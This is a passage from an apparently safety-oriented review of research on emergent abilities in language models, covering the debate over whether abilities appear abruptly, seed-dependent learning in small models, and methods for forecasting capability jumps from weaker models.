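On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on less text, and these stayed close to chance on all four. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tests are harder. The lettered answer format probably wasn't the obstacle, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start.

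To answer Schaeffer and colleagues, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model assigned to the right option, and it too began to improve only after the tipping point. The other was the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. They range from 0, for a model that is always certain of the right option, to 2, for one that is always certain of a wrong option. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

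When the right answers are spread evenly over the four options, a model that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can average no better than 0.75. It does worse if it is overconfident, averaging 1.02 if it gives 70% to a random option and 10% to each of the others. If a later model spreads its probabilities evenly, the score improves to 0.75 even though that model is no better at identifying the right answers.

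Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the tipping point, but it never got better than 0.75 until loss fell to about 2.2. They concluded that the early improvement was not progress on the task. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have the same explanation. Comparing its Brier scores with the guessing level on each test would help settle that.

Du and colleagues then proposed a new definition. An ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. With 0 standing for the level of guessing, they write a model's score as

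score = 0 if loss ≥ η, and f(loss) if loss < η

where η is the tipping point and f rises as loss falls. When developers train models of different sizes on the same amount of text, larger models reach lower loss. The tipping point in loss then becomes a tipping point in size:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

N₀ and α are constants, with α now positive, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. This explains how Wei and colleagues could find a threshold in size. That threshold moves because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more or better training text. Du and colleagues cite Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

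Scores stay flat up to the tipping point and then rise gradually rather than jumping. A developer whose models are all below that point learns nothing from their scores about where it is, but one with several models just past it can start to extrapolate.

Du and colleagues' reply also doesn't answer part of the original argument. They applied continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams. They scored the mathematics problems by counting exact answers, an all-or-nothing metric that could still obscure gradual progress. Another developer also can't simply watch for a loss of 2.2, because the figure depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite later work in which two models had matching average prediction errors but very different abilities after a shift in the data.

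### Leaderboards and later experiments

Both sides had relied mostly on a few families of models. Berti and colleagues describe a much broader reanalysis, published in 2025, in which Sun and Wang used two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The first set covered 1,186 models on six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. The second covered 4,569 models on six harder tests, including difficult mathematics and graduate-level science.

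Sun and Wang found that scores on the twelve tests changed continuously with model size, often in waves. No test showed the classic pattern of a flat line and then a sharp rise. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder tests. They call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

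In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) give more detail on what appears to be the first set, which they collected in January 2024. Half the models had fewer than about 6.6 billion parameters, and only 2% were in the largest bracket, 35 to 80 billion. More than half used the Llama architecture. Few of the leading companies' private models were on the leaderboard, so the data provide little evidence about the sizes at which Wei and colleagues found most of their thresholds.

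Pooling so many models can also hide sudden jumps. If ten model families each jumped from 25% to 60% on a test, but at different sizes, their average would climb in small steps, and a smooth curve through the points would show none of the jumps. If Du and colleagues are right that the threshold depends on loss, we should expect the jumps to come at different sizes, because the leaderboard's models were trained very differently. Sun and colleagues allowed for some architectures scoring higher than others overall, but in their main analysis they fitted one curve of score against size for all of them.

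Sun and colleagues write that none of their six curves has a flat stage, but they also write that MMLU scores do not increase until about 1.3 billion parameters, which means that curve starts flat. MMLU is one of the tests on which Du and colleagues found a tipping point. The reanalysis is good evidence that sharp jumps are not typical of public models in general, but weak evidence about whether one company's next model will jump on a particular test.

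Other recent experiments have found abrupt changes under controlled conditions. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how much of them the models learned. Below a certain share of biographies in the mix, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, the amount it memorized rose sharply. The researchers found a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds remained when they measured loss, a continuous metric.

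This result, like Huang and colleagues' finding that only larger models learned rare tasks, bears more directly on hazardous domains than most of the others. But it concerns memorizing biographies, and a threshold for memorizing facts need not imply one for using them to reason about biology. Chance may also account for part of some jumps, because identical models trained from different random seeds can end up with or without a skill.

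Some scholars think that neither kind of curve can answer the question. Berti and colleagues favor a stricter standard that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed in 2025, under which an ability is emergent only if researchers can identify a new and simpler mechanism inside the model that explains it. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) is confident that emergence is real but also thinks the debate over metrics and loss misses what it is. He thinks it comes from the interaction of many simple parts, whose joint behavior nobody can work out from the parts alone. These arguments are about what "emergence" should mean, and a developer trying to forecast the next model's abilities still has to ask whether anything measurable changes before an ability appears.

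### What each side concedes

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that exact-match scoring of long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because it didn't account for the sudden rise above chance in the quality of a model's intermediate steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some published examples of emergent abilities look like mirages, but they write that their paper does not claim large language models cannot have such abilities. They admit that errors on successive tokens are not independent, and that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla. They allow that other explanations may be true as well. One is that training teaches many small, separate skills, and a larger model is more likely to have every skill a task needs.

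Schaeffer was less cautious in a Stanford HAI article about the paper, where he suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable models with emergent abilities. The paper does not support such a broad reassurance. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Du and colleagues accept that most of their tests showed no tipping point, and they say larger models are not guaranteed to produce new ones. Sun and colleagues, in turn, do not reject emergence outright.

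Researchers still dispute whether a sufficiently fine measurement will always reveal progress before the score rises. Finer measurement did reveal early progress on GPT-3's arithmetic, and the more recent work with hinted mathematics problems also turned scores near zero into usable forecasts. On MMLU, Du and colleagues looked for early progress with two continuous metrics and found none. Developers have no good way to know beforehand which of these cases a new hazardous task resembles.

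### Which score matters for safety

Whichever side is right about the models, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. On the table's assumptions, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the project about 11% of the time. If a later model raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the completion rate rises to about 60%. The danger then rises sharply even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

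The smooth score may be better for predicting that rise. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or a very large test if the tester prefers an all-or-nothing metric. A developer that counts only completed projects would see a low rate and might conclude that the model is far from dangerous. Measuring each step as well would let the developer see that a modest further gain could be enough to make it dangerous. People who test models' cyberattack abilities often report both the steps a model completes and the attacks it finishes.

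A test's completion rate can understate the risk because an attacker may try again. With an 11% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give about a 69% chance that at least one succeeds. Retrying helps only if a failed attempt sets the attacker back little and the attacker can tell when one has succeeded.

The smooth score can also mislead if one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each of nine steps right and a 1% chance on the tenth. Its average accuracy per step is 89%, and a forecaster who applied the formula to that average would expect the model to complete the project about 32% of the time. The actual rate is under 1%. If the next model raises the hard step to 90%, the completion rate jumps to 82%, while the average rises only to 98%.

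Haiku's failure on mirror bacteria may have been of this kind, since one false claim spoiled most of its answer. In that case, an average over many points would not have helped much. The developer would have needed to know which step Haiku failed and whether the larger model was likely to fail it too.

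## Identical small models that learn a skill in some runs and not in others

Most of the graphs in that dispute rest on one training run for each model size. Training the same model again would give a slightly different result, because the starting parameter values are random and so, usually, is the order of the text. A number called the seed determines this randomness. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the seed. Some copies learned a skill and others never did. They argue that scale changes the odds of learning a skill, and that many apparent jumps come from plotting only one run at each size.

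### Two hundred runs at each size

Their main task was adding long numbers. They trained tiny models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a model had to learn a procedure that works on longer numbers than it had seen. They varied the models' depth (the number of layers) and width, and trained 200 copies at each size.

At many sizes, the copies formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The smallest models formed only the low-accuracy cluster. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses). Zhao and colleagues interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the task. Similarly, on a counting task, every one-layer model failed on longer sequences, regardless of width, although nearly all the answers were right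 at the training lengths.

These tasks do require a minimum model size, but it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. A developer who trained only one model per size would probably overestimate that minimum.

### How rising odds become a jump

If a share p of runs learn the skill, the average score over many runs is

average = p × (score of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (score of failed runs)

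Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and the odds of success rise steadily over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A developer who trains once at each size sees only scores of 0 or 90, not the average column. About 65% of the time, the five scores switch once from failure to success, which looks just like a threshold. The switch is most likely to come between sizes 2 and 3, but it could come anywhere. In another third of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. Averaging two or three runs per size helps only a little, because the average can still take only a few widely spaced values.

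Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on the addition task. The most common score jumped at one model size. The average score across all runs, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs all rose more gradually, except from two layers to three, where the cluster of successful runs first appeared.

They also show that graphs from single runs can look very different. On the counting task, one seed produced a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line. They picked these as the most extreme of 250 seeds, so the contrast is greater than a developer would usually see. Over part of the range of widths, wider models were less likely to learn to count than narrower ones, and the average score fell as width increased, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

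The average over many runs can also jump if the odds of learning the skill change quickly. In a grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues increased the share of helpful sentences in the training data, and at one step the average over 80 seeds rose from near zero to about 80%, though some seeds were still at zero.

### A score without a cutoff

The two clusters might still come from all-or-nothing scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued of many published jumps. To test this, Zhao and colleagues rescored the models with a continuous measure:

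error(f, X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ loss(f(x₀ … xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ)

Here f is the model, X is the set of test sequences and xᵢ is the token at position i of a sequence x. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the correct tokens up to that point. The score is the worst loss in each sequence, averaged over all the test sequences. A small change in the model's probabilities changes the score only slightly, so the score has no cutoff that could create a jump.

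They used the worst token's loss because errors are rare, and an average over the sequence would hide them. Take two models that answer with ten tokens. One gives the right token a probability of 99% nine times and 1% once. The other gives it about 62.5% every time. Their average losses are the same, about 0.47, but their worst losses are 4.6 and 0.47. Only the worst loss shows that the first model almost always gets one token wrong.

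The copies still formed clusters under this score, though the clusters were less distinct on the counting task, where the failed runs spread out more. This answers the objection that a cutoff created the clusters, but it does not show that every published jump has the same cause.

### Exam questions and grammar

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a four-choice exam set. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture of news and questions.

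When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, some copies of the smaller model had accuracy near 0%, while the rest scored 25% or above. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or better. The split among the smaller model's copies remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

But guessing gets 25% on this test, so a copy that scores near zero is failing to give valid answers. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether a copy had relearned the answer format, which is a much simpler skill than reasoning about the exam's 57 subjects. The experiment also tested how a trained model recovers from damage, which may not resemble learning from scratch.

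The grammar experiment did use models trained from scratch. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Increasing the depth to six layers made the models more consistent. Most then scored 100%, but a few consistently followed the wrong rule and scored zero, which was worse than the three-layer models.

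### Ten runs of each Pythia model

Evidence from ordinary language models comes from Pythia, a public family whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs with new random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) then looked for when each run acquired a skill.

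The repetition task gives a model a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number. The model succeeds if its most likely next token is the missing number. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size solved it. At 14, 31 and 70 million, only some runs had solved it by the end of training.

That result comes from a single string. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings, only seven of the ten 410-million-parameter runs solved them all. So a skill that looks certain on one question may depend on the seed for slightly different questions.

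In successful runs, models learned the task at scattered points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 60% between two saved copies. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring did not create the rise. For most of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart, so the rise could have taken several hundred steps, which is still quick compared with the whole run of 143,000 steps.

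### Finding the right attention pattern

Baherwani and colleagues trace the sudden change to attention heads. To repeat a string, a model needs to find where the current number appeared before and copy what came next. They found that one head had learned to attend to the preceding token and another to the token to be copied. Just before the skill appeared, both heads had spread their attention almost evenly.

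To test whether these attention patterns caused the change, they took the patterns from the copy saved just after the skill appeared and put them into the copy saved just before. Changing at most 16 attention heads this way recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy already had much of what it needed to do the task but was not attending to the right tokens.

In *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, Baherwani compares heads to lottery tickets. Each head has a chance of finding the useful pattern, and a larger model has more heads. Experiments on invented tasks support the comparison. Adding heads improved learning, and pushing them toward the correct pattern eliminated long periods without progress. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find.

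This is a reason to expect scale to raise the odds of learning a skill without guaranteeing it. The argument is most convincing for tasks like repetition, where the computation is easy once the model attends to the right tokens. A task that also needs obscure facts or a long chain of reasoning could fail for other reasons.

### What one failed run can establish

Suppose three of ten runs at a given size learn a dangerous skill. A developer who trains only once has a 70% chance of seeing failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they would need nine runs. Even if all ten runs had failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as one in four.

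Even if the developer is right that the tested model lacks the skill, it would be a mistake to conclude that models of that size lack it. Another company, or the same developer the next time it trains a model of that size, could get a different result. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns in its plain-language summary against relying on a single model to learn "what a given size is capable of".

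A single success is much more informative than a single failure. If one small model reliably performs a task, its size is sufficient, whatever happens in other runs. One failure barely distinguishes a size at which 30% of runs succeed from one at which 5% do, since the developer would see failure 70% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. It is also a poor basis for estimating the odds of success at the next size up.

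Esvelt's test of Haiku 3.5 has this limitation as well, because every reply would come from the same trained model however often he repeated the conversation. Repetition therefore can't show whether a Haiku 3.5 trained with another seed would have made the same false claim about mirror bacteria. It might not have, or it might have if the training data caused the error.

### Forecasting a skill within one run

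Developers rarely repeat large training runs, but they can observe a run in progress. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether signs inside a model can show that it is about to learn a skill. The skill was induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the preceding token, much like the one that Baherwani and colleagues found. This head usually forms before the model learns induction.

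Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an invented language, changing only the seed. All of them learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An existing formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses batch size and the length of text a model processes at once, so it predicts the same step for all 30. Howe instead used an alarm that went off when the early head reached a certain strength. It went off a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training time, and predicted almost perfectly which runs would learn sooner. The best alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but went off only 50 steps before induction.

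He then fixed the rule and tried it on new runs. It forecast a window of 300 steps, and induction appeared inside the window in all ten runs of a wider model and nine of ten runs on a new language. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between alarm and skill. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion:

time of skill ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

A range based on this rule contained the right time in all five runs at another learning rate.

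To test for false alarms, Howe built models that could not learn induction. For ten of them, he removed all repetition from the training text, and the alarm never went off. He then designed a language in which attending to the preceding token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. When he also required early signs of the behavior itself, the combined alarm gave no false alarms on either set. In the runs that did learn induction, it went off a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

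*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also disputes that timing is mostly random. It used an earlier internal sign to predict when an ability would appear in six Pythia models, and every prediction was within 25% of the true time.

Neither result contradicts the finding that some small models never learn a skill. Howe's main runs all succeeded, and his blocked models failed by design. He did not test the alarm on identical models when only some of them learn induction, which is the case that matters most for interpreting a small model's failure. He also needed to know beforehand which internal sign to watch. He acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no such known sign, and that developers of leading models have no deliberately blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

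### From toy tasks to frontier models

The clearest clusters come from Zhao and colleagues' addition and counting tasks, which may exaggerate the role of luck because they test how well models handle inputs longer than those they trained on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) advises against comparing model designs on this ability because the results are so sensitive to the random seed.

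Ordinary test scores vary much less between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the 50 Pythia runs on standard multiple-choice tests and found that accuracy was generally consistent within each model size, with only two outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a group of tests.

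Runs with similar average scores can still differ in particular skills. The Pythia runs, which differed on the repetition task, also agreed only moderately on individual answers, even when their total scores were alike. Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss get about the same scores may therefore hold for broad exams but not for a single skill, and a test of one biological threat is closer to a single skill.

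If scale keeps raising the odds of learning a skill, a frontier model will learn elementary skills such as repetition in practically every run. Luck would then matter mainly for skills at the edge of what the model can learn. Some hazardous abilities may be at that edge, particularly if developers have removed most of the relevant text. Allen-Zhu argues that learning depends more on chance when there are too few challenging examples and too few of intermediate difficulty. But frontier developers train their models much further after the initial run, which could teach a skill that the initial run missed by chance.

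Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Testing this directly would require training the same large model many times. Repeated runs are uncommon even for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, according to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). Howe notes that frontier developers have only one run of each model.

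## Two attempts to predict a jump from weaker models

A developer with only one run of each large model can still learn something from its weaker models. In 2024, two research groups tried to forecast from weaker models when stronger ones would start to succeed at a task. One group gave weak models extra training on the task and measured how much sooner their scores began to rise. The other collected the test scores of dozens of public models and looked for a pattern that held across all of them. Both used ordinary tests, such as arithmetic, exam questions and coding, and models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

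### When every model is guessing

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the hardest version of the problem, in which every model a developer has scores at chance on a task. The aim is to predict whether the next model will do better and, if not, how much stronger a model would have to be.

Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast results for GPT-4 across a thousandfold gap in compute, but on tasks where the weaker models already scored above the floor.

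They measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss, as Du and colleagues had, and described its scores with a similar curve, flat at first and then rising:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast scores rise once loss falls below E. The task was to estimate E using only models whose loss was still above it.

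The researchers used OpenLLaMA, a public family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which includes copies saved throughout training. On four tests, the two larger models rose above chance before their training ended, while the smallest stayed at or very near chance. The researchers could therefore make a forecast from copies of the smallest model and check it against the other two.

### How fine-tuning moves the jump

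Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models follow the same flat-then-rising curve, but their scores start to rise at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. When the researchers used more examples, the rise began in even weaker models. Models of different sizes with the same loss shifted by the same amount.

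On MMLU, giving the model five worked examples instead of none did not move the starting point. Changing only a small part of the model's parameters moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. So a tester who varies only the prompt may miss an ability that a little training would bring out.

The researchers then fitted a formula, which they call an emergence law, for how the starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

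E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k and α set how quickly the starting point moves as examples are added, and C is the starting point with a single example. With the invented values k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.8, scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.28 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 2.01 after 100. To forecast what an ordinary model will do, the researchers extended the curve down to the few examples a prompt contains. With five examples, the invented values give a starting point of 1.83.

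To fit the real curves, the researchers took six to nine saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each one on the full set of examples and on smaller and smaller random portions of it. The smallest portions that still produced a rise, often a few hundred examples, usually mattered most because they were closest to the value the researchers wanted to predict.

They could not say why fine-tuning moves the jump. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing mechanisms. If that happens here, some models that score at chance already have part of the ability, and they fail partly because the testing does not elicit it.

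### Up to four times more compute, in some cases

The table gives the main forecasts. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and CoLA asks whether sentences are grammatical. The last column shows how much more training compute the first model to score above chance needed than the strongest model used for the earliest successful forecast.

| Test | Forecast loss at the jump | Actual loss at the jump | Reach in compute |
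|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, and all four did. That margin is more generous than it sounds, since 0.1 is the difference between the models with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters in Meta's LLaMA 2 family. But most of the errors were much smaller.

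On CoLA, the researchers expected the jump at a lower loss, and so in a stronger model, than where it occurred. For a dangerous ability, predicting the jump too late is worse than predicting it too early. The researchers also gave a 90% range for each forecast, and the true value fell slightly outside it on both MMLU and CoLA. Four tests are too few to judge the ranges properly, but these two misses suggest that the ranges were too narrow.

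Predicting up to four times the compute ahead may not cover the next model in a family. Meta used more than five times as much compute for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 as for the 13-billion one, and the largest PaLM model used nearly nine times as much as the second largest. Snell and colleagues write that their range falls far short of OpenAI's, which was a thousandfold, and that high-stakes uses may need predictions that far ahead.

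When the method failed, its error was often large. On MMLU, the error was 0.08 when the researchers left out the two latest copies of the small model, 0.66 when they left out three and 2.3 when they left out four. On CommonsenseQA, two sets of random draws of fine-tuning examples, with the same numbers of examples, gave errors of 0.04 and 1.56. An error as large as 1.56 puts the predicted jump either at a loss that the weakest models have already passed or far below any loss that a language model is likely to reach. The second kind of error could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the jump is unlikely to happen.

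On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the researchers measured how far ahead the method could predict from the earlier success. The failed forecast fell just outside the margin, but someone making a real forecast would have no larger model to check it against and would not know which of the three to trust.

The researchers also tried the method on a harder test, a set of programming problems called APPS. LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. The researchers forecast that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of calculating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion. They could not check the forecast because that would require a larger LLaMA 2 model trained on the same data.

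In another experiment, they compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed mainly in their training text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, they correctly predicted that the second version would rise above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, with both losses measured on the same outside text. Better data had made the jump happen earlier without any increase in model size.

### Three measures of ability

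In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard tests, without training any models themselves. The tests covered subjects including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so the eight scores partly repeat the same information. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard technique that replaces many related scores with a few weighted combinations of them. Three combinations captured about 97% of the differences between models, and one captured nearly 80% by itself. That one roughly measures general ability, while the other two give extra weight to reasoning and to programming.

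Within a family, each measure rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute than others. The relation between the three measures and the score p on a new task, however, is the same for every family:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Because the second formula has no compute term, Ruan and colleagues could pool models from companies with very different training methods and get many more points on the curve than any one model family provides.

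Under this formula, a smooth improvement can look like a jump. In the version they fitted to a word-unscrambling task, each tenfold increase in compute (on the scale of the Llama 2 family) multiplies the odds of success by about seven. If one model scored 1%, the next three, each with ten times the compute of the last, would score about 7%, 36% and 80%. For three-digit subtraction, the odds rise about 245-fold, so a single tenfold increase takes the score from 1% to 71%. If only two or three models were tested, either task would seem to have a threshold.

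The formula can only produce smooth curves, so a good fit to a few points would not show whether jumps are real. Better evidence comes from the many models that fall on the steep part of the curve, and from forecasts for models the researchers left out of the fit.

### Four "emergent" tasks and GPT-4 as an agent

For those forecasts, Ruan and colleagues chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. They fitted the formula to weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would perform. They normally divided the two groups at the compute of the smallest Llama 2, with 47 models below it and 30 above. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models were already close to perfect that Ruan and colleagues had to lower the dividing line to a quarter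 of that compute.

The forecasts followed the actual scores closely, much more so than forecasts based on compute or model size. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, before many of the models they wanted to predict existed. Four months later they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

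They then turned to agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. On two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, they predicted the scores of the best-performing tenth of models from the rest, which they describe as weaker than GPT-3.5. The forecasts for GPT-4 were accurate on both collections, and the programming test had a large weight in both forecasts. When they left out the top fifth of models on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

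The same approach also predicted the effect of an elicitation technique. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to forecast how much stronger ones would gain on GSM8K from writing out their reasoning. A tester who sees little gain from this technique in a small model could therefore still estimate the gain in a larger one.

### What each method needs

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score on agent tasks from its own scores on MMLU, the programming test and other standard tests, so the result was not a forecast made before GPT-4 existed. In July 2024 they clarified in the paper that their predictions rely on test scores instead of training compute.

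Some of the predicted models used 75 times more compute than any model the forecast was based on, but a developer could not have had that much warning, because it would first have to train the new model and run the standard tests on it. The method is a cheap way to estimate how that model will do on a more difficult or expensive test, perhaps before release.

For a model that does not exist yet, the developer would have to guess its standard scores from its planned compute. Ruan and colleagues also tried forecasting task scores directly from compute within a single family. This usually took at least five models, and even then, for each of the two families they tried, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on the other.

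By contrast, Snell and colleagues needed nothing from the larger model, and their small models could all be close to chance. Ruan and colleagues needed at least a few models that were slightly better than chance. Few models were better than chance on the question in Persian, and the range of plausible forecasts for it was wide. But Snell and colleagues needed access to the small models' parameters, many examples with correct answers, and many separate rounds of fine-tuning. Outsiders can do this with public models, but usually not with a company's private ones.

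The two methods would fail under different conditions. The emergence law holds only if models with the same loss have the same abilities, and Snell and colleagues warn that this may not be true of models with a different design or ones trained on another model's outputs. Fine-tuning on one task may also do little for work that combines many skills, such as agent tasks. If the larger model is trained extensively after its main run, a forecast based on loss could place the jump too late.

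Leaked test questions are a greater risk for the pattern across models, because a model that has seen a standard test in training will seem more capable than it is. The method also depends on the standard tests being relevant to the task. The forecast missed the actual trend on one extra task, converting between English and phonetic symbols, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that the standard tests did not cover that skill. Forecasts of a narrow specialist skill in a hazardous domain could easily fail for the same reason.

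### Filling gaps is easier than looking ahead

An earlier study, *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), shows how much the difficulty of forecasting depends on what the forecaster already knows. Ye, Fu and colleagues collected more than 56,000 results from BIG-bench, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

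When they removed results at random and used the network to predict them, its predictions explained over 95% of the variation in scores. This mostly required filling gaps between known results. For example, a model's score on a task with two worked examples is not hard to guess from its scores with one and three.

They also removed all the results of the largest model in a family. The share of variation explained fell to 70% for GPT-3, with a typical error of 13 percentage points, and to 15% for PaLM, with a typical error of 27 points. PaLM came in only three sizes, so removing the largest left just two points from which to see a trend. Restoring a tenth of the missing results raised the share explained to 88% for GPT-3 and 68% for PaLM. Even a little testing of the new model greatly improved the predictions, which helps explain why the forecasts that used GPT-4's own scores did so well.

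Even 70% overstates how well anyone could predict a model's performance on a particular task. Some tasks are easier than others for nearly every model, so a formula that accounts for this will explain much of the variation without any information about jumps. In the gap-filling test, just combining a model's average with a task's average explained 71% of the variation.

Some tasks were much easier to predict than others. One of the most predictable was a modified arithmetic task from Wei's list of emergent abilities. Ye and colleagues think this was because the records already showed the jump in other models or with other prompts. On the least predictable tasks, scores changed with model size in ways that surprised the researchers. The wrong forecasts were often too high, and some included jumps that never happened. The researchers' method of picking out bad forecasts exaggerates this pattern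 somewhat, because their measure heavily penalizes any overestimate on tasks where every model does about equally badly.

Neither of the 2024 studies shows how often its method would give a false alarm, predicting a jump on a task that the next model still fails. Apart from the unchecked APPS forecast, the researchers tested their methods only on tasks that stronger models were known to be able to do.

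### Forecasting since 2024

By 2026 researchers could forecast much further ahead on at least one kind of task. The forecast made with hinted mathematics problems spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, so the fourfold range achieved in 2024 was a limit of one method.

Berti and colleagues describe two other approaches. One uses small models to predict how loss will fall as compute increases, then predicts test scores from loss. The other predicts which individual facts a model of a given size will learn from a given mix of training data. If the second approach could be made reliable, it would suit cases where a small model fails because it lacks one fact.

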